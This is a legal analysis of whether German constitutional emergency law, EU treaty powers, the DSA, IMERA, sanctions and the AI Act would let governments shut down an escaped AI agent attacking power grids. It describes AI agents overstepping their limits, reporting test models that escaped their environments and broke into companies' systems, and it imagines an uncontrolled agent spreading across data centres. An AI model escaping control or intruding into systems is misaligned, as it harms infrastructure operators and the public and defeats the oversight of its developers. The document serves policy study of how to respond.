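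German authorities have already treated a cyberattack as a disaster, although under state law. In July 2021 criminals encrypted the computers of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district in Saxony-Anhalt, and the district could no longer pay social benefits. It declared a state of disaster, which lasted more than six months, and the armed forces sent specialists to give technical assistance. Any authority may request such assistance from another under the first paragraph of Article 35, so the case does not settle what counts as a grave accident under the stricter second and third paragraphs.

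Article 35 would provide people and equipment to the four states without electricity, but it would not put the federal government in command. The federal government can tell Bavaria to send officers to Hesse, but it cannot tell the Hessian police which server to seize. Article 35 also does not create a power to seize a server. The Bavarian officers would enter the Frankfurt data centre under the Hessian police statute, which already applied before the blackout.

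### The Constitutional Court's rulings on hijacked aircraft

An incident in January 2003 led the courts to consider what soldiers may do under Article 35. A man circled over Frankfurt in a stolen motor glider and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's tower. The Bundestag then passed the Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) allowed the air force, as a last resort, to shoot down an aircraft that somebody intended to use against human lives. Several lawyers and a pilot filed a constitutional complaint because they might one day be on board such an aircraft.

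On 15 February 2006 the First Senate of the Constitutional Court declared the provision void. It held that Article 35 did not allow soldiers to use specifically military weapons in a disaster, so the federation had no power to pass it. It also held that the state violates human dignity and the right to life if it kills innocent passengers to save others, because doing so treats them as mere objects of a rescue operation. The court saw no such violation if the aircraft was unmanned or carried only the attackers.

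Shutting down a server is more like shooting down an unmanned aircraft than one full of passengers. The case would be harder if a data centre ran both the agent and the systems of twenty hospitals, because cutting the power might kill patients who have nothing to do with the attack. But officials would not be planning a shutdown that was certain to kill them, and could reduce the danger by moving the hospitals' systems first or disconnecting only some machines. A court would therefore probably examine whether the shutdown was proportionate rather than prohibit it outright.

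The governments of Bavaria and Hesse had also challenged the act, and their case came before the Second Senate, which disagreed with the First on the use of military weapons. The sixteen judges of both senates had to resolve the conflict. On 3 July 2012 they ruled that Article 35 allows specifically military means, but only as a last resort in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. They also held that if several states are in danger, the federal government as a whole must decide on the deployment, even in urgent cases.

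This ruling would matter if the army wanted to use its own hacking tools against the agent. It is unclear whether such a tool is a specifically military weapon, since the police may soon be allowed to enter computers to delete malware too. A program that physically destroys hardware and that only the armed forces possess would probably count as one. A long winter blackout might be catastrophic enough to permit its use, but the theft of customer data from four grid companies would not be.

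On 20 March 2013 the Second Senate applied the ruling to the rest of the act. It struck down the rule that let the defence minister decide in place of the whole government when time was short. By the same reasoning, neither the defence minister nor the National Security Council could decide to send soldiers to all four states, even if an AI agent was spreading by the minute. The cabinet can confer by telephone, provided the telephones still work. The police need not wait for the cabinet's decision, since their own powers do not depend on a deployment of troops.

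### When the existence of the state is in danger

Articles 91 and 87a(4) come closer to providing the single command that supporters of emergency powers would want. If a state faces an imminent threat to its existence or its democratic order and is unable or unwilling to deal with it, the federal government can place the police of that state and of others under its instructions. If the danger extends to several states, it can also instruct their governments. An official in Berlin could then direct the search for the agent's servers in Hesse and Thuringia.

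The threshold for Article 91 is much higher than for a disaster. A two-day power cut may kill people without threatening the existence of a Land such as Hesse. The threshold might be met if an AI agent disabled the police radio, government networks and the payment system for weeks, and the state could no longer enforce its decisions. It could also be met if an agent manipulated an election so severely that parliament no longer had a valid mandate. Article 91 does not require a human enemy, so an uncontrolled agent could in principle be the source of the danger.

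The rules on deploying soldiers fit an AI attack less well. If the police are not sufficient, Article 87a(4) lets the government use the armed forces to protect civilian property and to fight organised insurgents who have military weapons, a category that does not include software. Soldiers could guard a data centre, but the article gives them no general power to decide what runs there.

The Bundestag does not have to approve such a deployment beforehand, but either it or the Bundesrat can demand that the soldiers withdraw. Krieger points out that parliament can determine whether a state of defence exists but not whether an internal emergency does, and that the parliamentary system otherwise continues as normal.

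She also describes an old criticism of these rules. In the 1970s, when the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, was murdering and kidnapping people, the rules seemed useless because they gave the government no additional powers. Above all, it could not suspend existing laws, and changing them seemed to take too long. Officials secretly monitored conversations between imprisoned terrorists and their lawyers in Stammheim prison near Stuttgart, but the emergency constitution gave them no legal basis for this.

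The same would be true of AI. A federal minister who takes command of the Hessian police is bound by Hessian police law. If that law does not allow officers to prohibit a model that has caused no concrete danger, the minister cannot prohibit it either. Article 91 would let him coordinate sixteen police forces, but it would give him no new powers over OpenAI or a cloud company.

### The state of tension, and a vote that needs fewer members

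New powers over companies come mainly from ordinary statutes that the government can use only after a decision under Article 80a. The Bundestag can make one such decision by determining that a state of tension exists. The Basic Law does not define this state, but lawyers generally understand it as a serious international conflict that could lead to an armed attack on Germany. A model that escapes from an American test laboratory does not create such a conflict. The situation could qualify as a state of tension if the government had good reason to believe that a hostile intelligence service was directing the model in preparation for a military attack.

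The government would have to negotiate with opposition parties to get the required two-thirds majority. The CDU/CSU and the SPD won 328 of the Bundestag's 630 seats in 2025, and they would need 420 votes if every member voted. Even with the Greens' 85 seats, they would still need votes from the Left or the AfD. All three opposition parties voted against the new cyber-security powers in November.

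A state of tension would also let soldiers guard civilian sites and direct traffic where the country's defence requires it. The government could ask them to help the police protect such sites as well. This would be useful for power stations, and perhaps for data centres, but again it is not an order to the companies that own them.

The Bundestag can give special consent to the use of particular defence laws without determining a state of tension. This usually requires only a simple majority, which the government has. A two-thirds majority is necessary if the measures would oblige people to do certain civilian work or stop them from leaving their jobs. Article 80a does not list the circumstances in which the Bundestag may consent, so special consent is the most realistic route to additional powers during an AI attack. But the vote only makes the laws available, and most of them require the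 government to show that a measure serves defence.

No advance vote is needed if an alliance body, such as NATO's council, has decided on the measures and the federal government has agreed. NATO has held since 2014 that a cyberattack can trigger its duty of mutual defence. But its members decide unanimously, and they would be very unlikely to treat an accident at a software company in one of their own countries as an attack on the alliance.

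### What the supply laws would let the government order

Once Article 80a permits its use, the Economic Security Act of 1965 (Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz) lets the government issue ordinances on how companies produce, process, deliver and use goods, and on certain services. The government may do so to secure the supplies that the population and the armed forces need for defence, and only as far as the market cannot provide them.

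This power over companies goes well beyond moving police officers. During the blackout, the government might require a manufacturer to supply transformers to the grid companies before its other customers. If the planned reform extends the law to software and IT services, the government might also require a cloud company to reserve computers for hospitals. Even then, its power to order the company to shut down an AI model would be doubtful.

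Officials rationing electricity could have good reason to disconnect a data centre that uses as much as a small town, and this would stop the agent running there. But they would have to choose the data centre because of how much electricity it uses and how little the population depends on it. If they left an equally large and unimportant data centre connected because it hosted no suspicious model, a court could see that the shortage was a pretext. They would also hardly need Article 80a, because the Energy Security Act lets the government distribute scarce energy without a vote under that article.

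Telecommunications law has the same limits. Its rules for crises were in a separate act on securing post and telecommunications until 2021, when they moved into the Telecommunications Act. They require companies to keep basic services running during serious disruptions and to give priority to customers such as public authorities and rescue services. Because they apply after natural disasters, grave accidents, sabotage and terrorist attacks as well as in a state of tension or defence, the government can in most cases rely on them without emergency powers.

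These rules could keep a control centre connected while engineers try to stop the agent. Because their purpose is to keep connections open, an official could not use them to disconnect the server on which the agent runs. To order traffic blocked, the official would have to rely on police law or the BSI Act.

Other defence laws concern people and property. The Labour Security Act (Arbeitssicherstellungsgesetz) can stop employees in essential jobs from resigning, which might keep the few engineers who understand a damaged control system in their jobs. The Federal Requisition Act (Bundesleistungsgesetz) lets authorities demand the use of movable property for defence or to avert a threat to the existence of the state. A server is movable property, so this act may come closest to an emergency power to take hardware. But it would add little in Frankfurt, where the police can already seize a server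 that presents an immediate danger.

The supply laws show that emergency law sometimes creates new powers over companies. But almost all of these powers let the state require a company to keep producing, keep delivering or hand something over, not to switch a product off.

### Is an uncontrolled agent an armed attack?

The state of defence brings the most extensive changes and has the most demanding trigger. Federal territory must be under armed attack or about to be. Von Lewinski writes that its drafters had in mind classic wars between states, specifically Soviet tank armies. He adds that German law has come to treat terrorism and cyberattacks, even those by foreign states, mainly as matters of internal security.

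That history does not exclude a cyberattack. If a foreign army used malware to open a dam above a town, the result could be the same as if it had dropped a bomb. The federal government stated in a March 2021 position paper that a cyber operation can be an armed attack under international law if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one. Article 115a is German constitutional law and could have a narrower meaning, but it would be odd if international law let Germany defend itself against an armed attack that did not count as one under its own constitution.

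A more serious obstacle is that no state is behind the agent. The government also accepts in its paper that non-state groups can commit armed attacks, so a terrorist organisation's deliberate release of an agent might count as one. If a company loses control of its model, there is damage but perhaps no attacker. Nobody has decided to use force against Germany, and there is no enemy with whom it could make peace. A court that followed the wording closely would probably treat this as a grave accident, even if many power stations failed. The result would change if a hostile state had taken over the escaped agent and was directing it against German targets.

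During the first night, the government might be unable to tell these cases apart. Investigators often need weeks to establish who is behind a cyberattack, and an agent can leave misleading traces. The Bundestag would have to decide whether Germany was under armed attack without knowing who was responsible. Ministers would have good reason to start with Article 35, which does not require them to know this, and to reconsider if the evidence pointed abroad.

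Article 115a requires a two-thirds majority for the Bundestag to determine a state of defence, but the Bundesrat can consent with an ordinary majority of its votes. Von Lewinski, by contrast, describes the decision as requiring two-thirds in both chambers. The federal president then announces the state of defence. If an armed attack has begun and the federal bodies cannot decide in time, the Basic Law treats the state of defence as having been declared when the attack began. People can establish that moment when there are tanks at the border, but it may be harder to establish when an AI agent has spent months inside a grid company's network before causing any damage.

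#### New commanders and faster laws

Once a state of defence exists, command of the armed forces passes from the defence minister to the chancellor. According to Legislationline's translation, the federal government can use the Federal Police throughout the country and give instructions to state governments. In urgent cases it can also instruct state authorities directly, for example the police in Frankfurt, without going through the Hessian government. If the federal bodies cannot act, the state governments may take the same measures in their own territory.

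The government can present urgent bills to the Bundestag and the Bundesrat at the same time, and the two debate them together without delay. The federation can also legislate on matters that normally belong to the states, including general police law. Parliament could therefore pass a law, possibly within a day, that lets a single federal authority shut down any data centre in Germany. This law would be necessary because Articles 115a onwards do not contain such a power.

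If the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, the Joint Committee, an emergency parliament of 48 members, can exercise the powers of both chambers. It must first determine, by two-thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of its members, that the Bundestag cannot act. The Bundestag supplies 32 of the members, in proportion to the strength of its parliamentary groups. Each of the sixteen states sends one member, who is not bound by the state's instructions.

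The committee could pass the shutdown law, but it cannot amend or suspend the Basic Law. The Bundestag can repeal the committee's laws at any time with the Bundesrat's consent, and they lapse no later than six months after the state of defence ends. Krieger stresses that the courts also continue to work. Von Lewinski doubts that anyone can know whether such a detailed division of responsibilities would work in a real war. After an attack on communications, the committee's 48 members would first have to find a secure way to meet.

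One special rule for a state of defence allows a federal law to depart provisionally from the usual compensation requirements for expropriation. Under such a law, the government could take over an AI company's data centre and settle the final compensation later. This is a substantial power over a company, but it too requires a statute, and it concerns the payment more than the permission to take the property.

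Even an emergency law that placed every data centre in Germany under federal control would not reach the agent's copies on servers in France or the Netherlands.

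## The case for emergency powers at EU level

To stop the copies in France and the Netherlands, the German government would have to ask the French and Dutch governments for help. Each would need a suitable power in its own law and officials with time to use it. An EU regulation would avoid these separate requests because it binds companies in all 27 member states from the same day. It would also match how developers sell frontier models, typically releasing them in most or all of the Union at once. A ban in one country therefore does little to stop people who can route their traffic through another.

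Supporters of a common response can point to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), a regulation written in response, governments restricted trade and travel without coordinating, and the Commission lost several weeks, partly because it was unclear which national authority to contact. A lack of coordination could also undermine restrictions on AI. If Germany blocked a model while Ireland left it online, an agent running on that model could keep operating from Irish servers.

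The EU can act only where the member states have given it a power in the treaties, a principle known as conferral. The treaties do not give any EU body the power to declare a general state of emergency. A Commission president who wanted to shut down a model across Europe would therefore, much like a German chancellor, have to find a provision that covers the particular order. The possible provisions are spread across economic policy, civil protection, platform law and foreign policy.

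### Article 122: fast laws for economic difficulties

Since 2020 the EU has responded to most of its major crises at least partly through Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). *EU Emergency*, an article in the Columbia Journal of European Law, describes it as a source of non-legislative emergency powers for the Council, where member state governments vote. The article's first paragraph allows "measures appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when certain products, such as energy, become very hard to obtain (European Union, 2012). The second paragraph concerns financial assistance to a member state in serious difficulty, so it could fund repairs after an attack but could not be the legal basis for an order to a company.

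The Commission has to propose the measure. The Council then decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. No single government can veto the measure, although the Council needs unanimity to change the Commission's proposal, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Article 122 TFEU as a Legal Basis for Energy Emergency Measures*. Adopting such a measure used to require unanimity too, under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

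Parliament has no vote on measures under Article 122 TFEU (Mańko 2025, *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*). Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, writes that the Council merely informs Parliament. According to *EU emergency measures in energy law*, only Article 122(2) contains a duty to do so, and Article 122(1) does not.

The Council has used the article for very different purposes. In 2020 it lent member states up to €100 billion for short-time work schemes. In 2022, when Russia was cutting gas deliveries, it adopted several energy regulations. One of them capped the revenues of certain electricity producers and made oil, gas and coal companies pay a levy on surplus profits. In May 2025 it created SAFE (Security Action for Europe), which offers up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases.

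On 12 December 2025, the Council prohibited the transfer of the Russian central bank's frozen reserves, worth about €210 billion, back to Russia. Until then, the freeze had depended on sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months. Article 122 allowed the Council to impose a longer-lasting ban even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

Most of these measures provided money or organised supplies, which would do little against a dangerous model. The Russian assets regulation is a more relevant precedent because it restricts what Euroclear, the private Belgian securities depository that holds most of the reserves, may do with them.

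### Parliament's case against SAFE

Verfassungsblog (2025) describes SAFE as part of a trend of relying on emergency powers that leave Parliament out, which began in the pandemic and was reinforced during the energy crisis. In June 2025, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted to take the Council to court over this, by twenty votes to none with three abstentions (Eunews, 2025). Parliament decided to sue on 20 August.

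The Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), a note from its legal service, summarises Parliament's two complaints. Parliament argues that SAFE pursues defence industrial policy, so the Council should have based it on Article 173 TFEU, which would have given Parliament a say. It also argues that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of Article 122. Critics included members of the centre-right EPP, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's political family. Gomart, Bellamy and colleagues (2025) raised Parliament's exclusion in a written question to the Commission.

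Defence Commissioner Andrius Kubilius answered the criticism by calling Article 122 the "sole and appropriate" legal basis, according to Eunews. Parliament is not trying to stop the loans. It asked for the regulation's effects to continue until the Court of Justice rules, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*.

The case, C-560/25, was still pending in April 2026, when Chieze wrote in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, a paper for the European army forum Finabel, that she expected the Court to uphold the regulation. She places SAFE between emergency solidarity and ordinary industrial policy, and derives four conditions for using Article 122: urgency, exceptional circumstances, a limited duration and solidarity. She also warns that emergency procedures are becoming normal.

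### Could the Council suspend an AI model?

No court has applied Article 122 to an AI model. Suppose the agent from the January blackout spreads from German grid companies to French and Polish ones, and depends on a model running in several European data centres. In response, the Commission proposes a regulation under Article 122 that bans cloud companies for three months from running the model and requires network operators to block its traffic. Such a regulation would go further than the AI Act, under which the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn applies only to the provider.

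Article 122 fits fairly well once the power has failed. There are then severe difficulties in the supply of electricity, and removing their cause is at least as appropriate as rationing the remaining supply. The prohibition would also be urgent, exceptional and temporary. It is less obvious that it would meet the requirement of solidarity. In a 2015 case about Greek debt, the General Court held that measures under Article 122(1) must be based on assistance between member states, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2017. The Commission could argue that a country whose own grid still works would be giving up a useful service to protect its neighbours.

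Article 122 would be much harder to use before any damage had occurred, based on a test report showing that a model could break into power grids. Supporters would say that the words "in particular" make supply problems only one example, and that attacks on infrastructure would cause enormous economic harm. The Council used similar reasoning for the Russian reserves when it cited the economic consequences of returning them. But nearly every serious danger has economic consequences, so if these were enough, Article 122 would become a general emergency clause, which the member states never put into the treaties.

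The Court usually determines a measure's legal basis from its aim and content. A preventive ban on a model would aim mainly at public security and would regulate a product on the internal market. The EU adopted the AI Act, which covers such products, chiefly under Article 114 TFEU and with Parliament's approval. A Council victory in the SAFE case would not settle the legal basis for such a ban, because loans for arms purchases are closer to economic policy than a ban on software is.

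The ordinary legislative procedure can be very fast when everyone wants it to be. In March 2020, Parliament and the Council took 17 days to adopt the Commission's first proposal to release EU funds against the pandemic. In the summer of 2022, the Council took 16 days to adopt a regulation on saving gas without Parliament. Supporters of emergency powers might point out that the Digital Omnibus on AI took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. But the similar times in 2020 and 2022 weaken the claim that leaving Parliament out saves much time. Article 122 would still help if a majority in Parliament opposed the ban.

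Even a justified regulation would depend on national authorities to check the data centres and impose penalties. The developer could challenge the regulation in Luxembourg, but the prohibition would apply in the meantime unless the court ordered otherwise, because an action there does not by itself suspend an EU act.

### The solidarity clause

Sapienza (2022) discusses Article 122 together with two other treaty articles that refer to a "spirit of solidarity". One of them, Article 222 TFEU (the solidarity clause), requires the EU and its member states to act jointly if a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. It sounds closer than Article 122 to what a government would need in an AI emergency.

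In 2013 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief said that a particularly serious cyber incident could justify invoking the clause. An escaped agent that cuts off the electricity could count as a man-made disaster even if nobody intended it. Under a Council decision of 2014, the affected government can invoke the clause when it believes that the crisis clearly overwhelms its own capacity and the help already available. It sends its request to the Council presidency and the Commission. The presidency then brings the governments together through the EU's political crisis arrangements (IPCR), while the Commission's emergency centre coordinates offers of help.

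That help might include generators from Sweden, cyber-security specialists from Estonia and soldiers from Austria, but it would not include a ban. Article 222 requires the Union to mobilise "all the instruments at its disposal", meaning those it already has. If no existing law lets the EU order a cloud company to shut down a server, invoking Article 222 does not give it that power. French police would still have to disconnect the servers in Lyon under French law, though the joint crisis meetings might get the German request to them sooner.

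### The Digital Services Act in a crisis

Two ordinary EU laws contain crisis clauses that might apply. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) can lead to restrictions on an AI service, while the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act is designed to keep supplies moving.

Under Article 36, a crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of the national coordinators, including Germany's Bundesnetzagentur.

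The Commission may then require the provider of a very large platform or search engine to:

- assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat;
- take specific, effective and proportionate measures to prevent or limit that contribution;
- report to the Commission on what it has done.

These requirements can last for up to three months. The Commission may extend them by up to three more if the board recommends it.

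Because the Commission has designated ChatGPT under the DSA, it could address such a decision to OpenAI. If criminals were using ChatGPT's agents to attack hospitals in several countries, OpenAI might turn off certain functions, tighten its filters or stop accepting new accounts. But the DSA leaves the choice of measures to the provider, so the Commission cannot use Article 36 to order ChatGPT offline. If the Commission finds the measures ineffective, it can, after consulting the board, require OpenAI to review them.

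The clause can therefore lead to new safeguards, the second of the six measures listed, and perhaps to a temporary restriction on access if the provider chooses one. It does not help against an agent running on downloaded weights in a Frankfurt data centre, because no provider of a very large service could stop or restrict it.

### The act that keeps supplies moving

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA) has applied since 29 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*. Its recitals list large-scale cyberattacks among the crises it might cover.

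The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act defines a crisis as an exceptional, unexpected and sudden event of extraordinary scale that disrupts free movement or supply chains in the internal market. Its vigilance mode covers a threat that could become an emergency within six months, and allows closer monitoring of supplies. Its emergency mode requires a crisis that is already seriously affecting the market. The Council activates either mode on a proposal from the Commission, which takes advice from a board of member-state representatives. Each activation lasts up to six months, and the Council can extend it by up to six months at a time.

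After the January blackout, grid companies across Europe might all be looking for transformers. The Council could put transformers on a list of crisis-relevant goods. If the shortage was severe and persistent and nothing else had worked, the Commission could ask a manufacturer to serve the worst-hit grid companies first. The manufacturer could refuse. It would risk a fine, of at most €100,000, only if it expressly accepted the request and then broke its promise deliberately or through gross negligence.

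The Commission's 2022 proposal for the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act would have let it instruct companies to prioritise certain orders without their consent, according to *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, an article in the Common Market Law Review. Parliament and the Council removed this power.

The Commission can also demand information, but only about production capacity, stocks, expected output and supply disruptions. It could not require a company to say whether a model passed its safety tests. The act excludes semiconductors and electricity, so the Commission could not use it to redirect AI chips or ration a data centre's power.

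IMERA contains no power to ban a model, and could make a national ban harder. If hospitals used an AI service to detect intrusions and the Council listed it as crisis-relevant, member states would not be allowed to restrict its cross-border supply in ways that caused shortages. Their measures would also need a time limit and could not discriminate based on where a company has its seat. Member states would remain responsible for national security, so Germany could still try to justify an exception on that ground.

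### Sanctions against those behind an attack

The EU can also act against the individuals and organisations behind a cyberattack. Since 2019 the Council has been able to put them on a cyber sanctions list. The Council freezes their assets in the EU, and nobody in the EU may make money or other economic resources available to them. Individuals also face a travel ban. The first listings, in July 2020, concerned Russian, Chinese and North Korean attacks, including the malware campaigns WannaCry and NotPetya.

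If the Council put an AI company on the EU sanctions list, the company's European customers could no longer pay for subscriptions, and a data centre in Frankfurt could probably no longer rent servers to it. That would hurt most companies more than a fine. But the asset freeze would not disable copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

The conditions for a listing are demanding. The attack must have had a significant effect or, if it failed, a potentially significant one. The Council considers factors such as the disruption of essential services, the number of people and countries affected, the economic loss and the data stolen. The attack must also be an external threat, for example because it came from outside the EU or used infrastructure outside the EU. If a Hamburg company launched an attack from its own servers in Germany, without help from abroad, the regime would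 not apply.

The Council then has to connect a person or company with the attack. It can list those responsible, those who gave financial, technical or material support, and those who took part in other ways, such as by planning it. If someone challenges their listing in court, the Council must show that its reasons rest on a sufficiently solid factual basis. Intelligence services may know who directed an agent, but a listing is risky if they refuse to let the judges see how they know.

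An accident, such as a developer losing control of a test model, would not normally qualify, because the recitals say that sanctions should focus on wilful attacks. All 27 governments must also agree to a listing. They might do so for a criminal group that sells attack agents, but a unanimous vote to list a large American developer is hard to imagine.

Sanctions can also target a service instead of its owner's bank accounts. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council banned companies from distributing the Russian state media outlets RT and Sputnik in the EU, including through internet providers and apps. The General Court upheld the ban on RT France that July. If a hostile state controlled a chatbot and used it against Europe, the Council could try to model a new sanctions regulation on the 2022 ban. This would be the quickest EU route to blocking an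 AI service on security grounds, if no government vetoed it.

### What Brussels is planning for an AI crisis

The European Commission has not presented AI as a reason for new emergency powers. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, describes the EU's existing legal framework as capable of managing the cyber risks of the most advanced AI, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The Commission wants member states and companies to prioritise implementing existing laws.

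The measures in the European Commission's factsheet (2026) mostly add technical capacity. They include a blueprint to help European organisations gain access to the best AI tools for cyber defence, secure environments for testing models, and a call in 2027 to establish an EU capacity for evaluating models. The evaluators could give the Council the evidence it would need for an emergency measure, but they will not be available for a crisis this winter.

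General crisis planning has a similar emphasis. The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) counts joint vaccine purchases, support for jobs and the recovery fund among the EU's successes in past crises. In June 2025, the member states agreed on a revised "cyber blueprint", which explains how national and EU bodies should work together in a large cyber incident. The blueprint is a recommendation and gives no one the power to issue orders to companies.

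The Commission's own advisers are more worried about the existing safeguards. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement of 16 November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. Their central advice is still to enforce the AI Act and other existing laws. For uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, they call for stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. These are precautions to take before a crisis, when Article 122 is weakest.

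*AI Preparedness*, a report by the European think tank CFG, considers five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a "takeoff" in which AI systems automate their own improvement. It looks for policies that would be useful in several of them, because a government that plans for only one may be unprepared for another. The same caution applies to emergency law, since a power written for an AI agent that attacks power grids might be useless if the first crisis is a sudden loss of access to American models.

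The Commission could at least rehearse both cases. IMERA requires it to run a stress test for an internal market crisis at least once every two years, and it can largely choose the scenario.

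## Does the law reach unreleased models and providers abroad?

The AI Act regulates products that companies offer in Europe. The models behind the 2026 incidents were being tested internally by their developers, most of them American. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, after incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, Google said in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a security test. The first dispute over the Commission's new powers is therefore whether the Act applied to these models.

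### What the Act exempts

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model from the Act until the developer places the model on the market or puts it into service. Under the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, developers must still obey other EU law while they test, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a preprint from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, looks to EU chemicals law for the dividing line. That law treats small experiments under controlled conditions as scientific, and work to improve a product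 or its manufacture as product-oriented. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive people so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a system used to find cheaper ways to train the next commercial model would not. Pistillo admits that size is a doubtful test, since the particle collider at CERN is a very large scientific project.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) is a greater obstacle for the Commission, because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this means that a model still in the laboratory is not legally a general-purpose AI model, however capable it is, so the Commission's powers over general-purpose models do not apply to it.

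Recital 97, which explains the definition, can be cited by both sides. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties do not apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk, however, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital repeats the exception for research before release but limits it to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping. The words "sole purpose" do not appear in Article 3(63), and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

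### The escaped test models

Some lawyers conclude that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The wording supports them, because placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity. A company that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

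A Commission official took a broader view in October. According to Punto Informatico, the official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase. The official said the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

This trigger does not appear in the Act. The definition of systemic risk includes an impact on the EU market, but it describes a kind of danger, not when the rules start to apply. The closest provision is Article 2(1)(c), which covers AI systems from outside the EU if their output is used in the EU. An agent's commands to a server in Paris could count as "output", but the provision covers systems, not models. The recitals also refer to output that somebody intends for use in the EU, and nobody intended these attacks.

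The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either. The Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An agent that breaks out of a sealed environment is not taking part in such a test. The exception is easier to argue for where the developer left the test connected to the internet. Google's model had found information online before it guessed its way into the companies' systems, so its test may not have been sealed.

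The purpose of the exemption supports the official's position. Under recital 25, the exemption is meant to protect innovation and the freedom of science, and exempting laboratories is easier to justify if the harm stays inside them. On the restrictive reading, a company would have more duties under the Act when it releases a harmless update than when its test agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems. But a court can use purpose only to choose between meanings that the words allow, and courts are especially reluctant to stretch words when the result is a fine.

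The Commission can make a better argument than its official did, based on the model's lifecycle. It told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a mass of data. Anything the developer later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If an escaped agent was running on a new version of a model that Europeans were already using, the Commission can therefore argue that the model was on the market and that the testing exemption had ended.

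The outcome therefore depends on which models were involved. Tech Policy Press reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent that attacked Hugging Face. The Commission declined to comment when asked in September about specific model versions and whether they were available in the EU, according to the German trade site etailment.

The life-cycle argument is weaker for an entirely new model, but it still has some support. Article 55 mentions risks that come from a model's development. Under the guidelines, developers should also estimate the computation before the large training run starts, so the duty to notify the Commission can arise before there is a model to test. The legal information service Lexis+ noted in 2025 that although the Act exempts development, some of its duties concern that stage.

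On a restrictive reading, these duties apply only to a "provider", and a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market. Under this reading, a developer that plans a European release has to manage the risks early, and the Commission can later examine how it did so, but a developer that never releases its model has none of these duties. This seems the most faithful reading of the text, but it means a company could have the fewest duties for a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

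According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a report under the Act after its models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. If the Commission tries to fine the company for this, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report yet, which could force a decision on the question.

### Models that only their developer uses

A model can also leave the test phase without reaching a customer. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Developers now use their models to write code and to help build the next generation of models.

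In its guidelines, the European Commission counts some of this internal use as placing a model on the market. For the use to count, the model must serve processes essential for providing a product or service to others, or processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that checks every answer a chatbot gives to customers in Germany would probably meet this condition. A model that writes part of the chatbot's code is a less clear case, because the company could say that its engineers would have managed without it.

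Pistillo goes further, arguing that a model usually needs tools and permissions to be useful to staff, so the developer builds it into an AI system. Under recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market once the developer puts that system into service for its own employees. Only work before this point, and genuinely scientific models, would remain exempt.

This argument is weakest when a system is used outside the EU, because putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if the use takes place "in the Union". An engineer in Dublin who uses an internal coding agent probably meets that condition, but a team in San Francisco might not, even if its work ends up in a European product. The argument also does not settle the 2026 cases, in which the developers were evaluating their models rather than using them for work.

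### What would settle the dispute

The European Commission could revise its guidelines within months, and companies would then know what to expect. But the guidelines do not bind companies, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission calls its regulatory considerations on AI agents "only preliminary".

A formal decision would carry more weight because the developer could challenge it in court. If the Commission fined a developer over an escaped test model, the developer would have about two months to sue in the General Court, and the loser could appeal to the Court of Justice. A final ruling could take years, and might never come if the developer ended the case by agreeing to binding commitments.

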